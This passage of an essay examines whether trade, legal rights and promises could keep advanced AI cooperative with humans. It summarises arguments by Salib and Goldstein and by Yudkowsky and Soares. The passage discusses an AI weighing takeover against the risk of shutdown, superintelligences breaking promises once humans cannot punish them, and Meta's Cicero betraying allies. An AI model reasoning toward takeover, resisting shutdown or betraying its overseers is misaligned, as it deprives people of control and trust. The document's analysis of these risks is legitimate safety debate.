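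Salib and Goldstein support their proposal with evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The evidence is relevant to whether trade can make enemies less hostile, but in each case both sides were human and neither could do the other's work at a fraction of the cost.

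Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing left to offer. An AI might trade for human resources at first, but once it had them, it would have reason to keep trading only if human labour were still valuable to it. They think comparative advantage could keep that labour valuable for much longer than most people expect. They also mention that humans might prepare a system to destroy resources the AI wanted if it ever took over. Those resources would be a hostage, but they would protect humans only if the AI couldn't disable the system first.

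Some experts worry that rights for AIs would make it illegal to switch a dangerous one off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time and legal systems resolve those conflicts, so an AI could have rights without making an off-switch unlawful. Clear rules might also reduce the AI's reason to fight. In Saklakov's example, lowering the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period reduces the maximum value of a takeover to the AI from 49 periods' reward to 8. An AI that had to give up less than 8 periods' reward to take over would still do it.

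### Why an AI might break its word

Everything so far treats reciprocity as a strategy. If an AI instead kept promises on principle, humans could rely on it even after it stopped needing them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't expect AIs to do this. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that humans could still shut down. The AI promises that if humans let it become a superintelligence, it will spend a large part of the universe's resources on a future they would love. Once it is a superintelligence, humans can't punish it for breaking that promise.

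Yudkowsky and Soares think that human honour is an accident of evolution. Keeping promises was useful to people who would deal with one another again. Natural selection produced a general dislike of cheating because it could not easily produce a mind that kept promises only when its reputation was at stake. They doubt that training an AI would produce the same dislike. An AI could learn to keep its promises where that was useful without coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake.

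Yudkowsky and Soares add that human honour often fails when power is very unequal. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In the eighteenth century, the East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's forces, become Bengal's ruler, but the company itself soon effectively ruled Bengal. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that other rulers rewarded their supporters generously. Together, the examples show that human honour is unreliable, though some people keep faith when they have no need to.

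An AI might sincerely want to make a binding deal with humans. Suppose a reckless developer is two months from building a rival that would destroy both humanity and the AI. The AI would gain by making a deal and keeping it. But humans couldn't tell such an AI from one that was lying or was mistaken about what it would later become. It could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they would have no way of knowing whether the tools worked.

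Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to buying a used car. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, you should buy only if you are more than 80% sure that it works. But a salesman who sees that you can't tell the difference will bring out a broken one, so your ignorance also makes the car more likely to be broken.

In theory, agents that can read each other's minds can check whether their cooperation will be returned. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Two superintelligences might make deals in a similar way, but humans can't inspect an AI and prove what it will do after it has become far more intelligent.

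Yudkowsky has also claimed that reciprocity makes strategic sense only under narrow conditions. The agent must follow logical decision theory, which means choosing as if it were settling what every agent that reasons the same way will do. The other party must be good at predicting such agents, and it must have negotiating power. One objection is that repeated dealings require much less. A purely self-interested player has good reason to cooperate with a simple program that plays tit-for-tat, although the program predicts nothing. One answer is that the program does have negotiating power, because it can make the player's later rounds worse. If negotiating power includes this, repeated dealings remove the need for the other two conditions, but humans still need some way to affect what the AI gets later.

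Thompson reaches a different conclusion from Yudkowsky and Soares, but none of them expects an AI to honour a bargain out of gratitude. Thompson's ASI holds back while it still needs people to produce things, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that has reached the last round of the game and needs nothing more from people. Both accounts can be right about different periods, and humans might not know when one period had given way to the other.

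The prediction that an AI would have no honour is less secure than the prediction that it would not need humans, because it rests on an analogy with evolution and a view of what training does to minds that nobody has yet built. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that weaker AIs may keep deals, particularly if developers train them to behave like honourable people, but they expect this to break down in a superintelligence. They compare the change to growing up, since few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. Years of honourable behaviour by one AI would therefore be only weak evidence of how its successor would behave.

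Salib and Goldstein mention that Cicero, an AI Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy, persuaded human players to form alliances with it and then betrayed them. But betrayal is a normal way to win at Diplomacy, so Cicero's record is weak evidence of how an AI trained to keep its word would behave.

### When developers make the promises

Today the developer is usually the stronger party. Suppose a developer promises a model ten hours of computing time for the model's own purposes if it finishes a difficult piece of work. If the model finishes and the developer withholds the hours, the model can't sue for them. Salib and Goldstein explain that an owner may cancel such a bargain at will, take whatever the model earned and forbid it to deal with anyone else.

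A developer can also retrain the model so that it no longer wants the ten hours, which no employer can do to a worker. Emerson described weaker parties who come to want less because the stronger one gives them so little, but here the developer could make that change itself. If the model doesn't complain, that could be because it received what it was promised or because it no longer wants it.

Some users have already made AI models promises that the users did not intend to keep. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if a user offered it $2,000, and some people regarded the offer as an ordinary way to improve a prompt. Yudkowsky and Soares think such false promises are wrong, even in research. They doubt that ChatGPT is conscious, but they don't think fair dealing depends on consciousness. They argue that intelligent aliens who made an agreement with us shouldn't have to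 worry that we would break it after deciding they weren't conscious. They also don't think the prediction that a superintelligence will betray us excuses betraying AIs first.

A developer that keeps its promises might find later models more willing to believe it. Unlike a party with an ordinary reputation, though, the developer has much control over what those models learn about the past. A public record kept by someone else would be better evidence, and a right to sue would be better still. But the people who granted that right could repeal it, so a model would be relying on their continued interest in trading with similar AIs.

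That interest may not last long for any particular model. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. Once the replacement is ready, the owner has little to gain from keeping its word to the old model. The old model is then in the position Thompson's humans would be in if machines could make the zinc.
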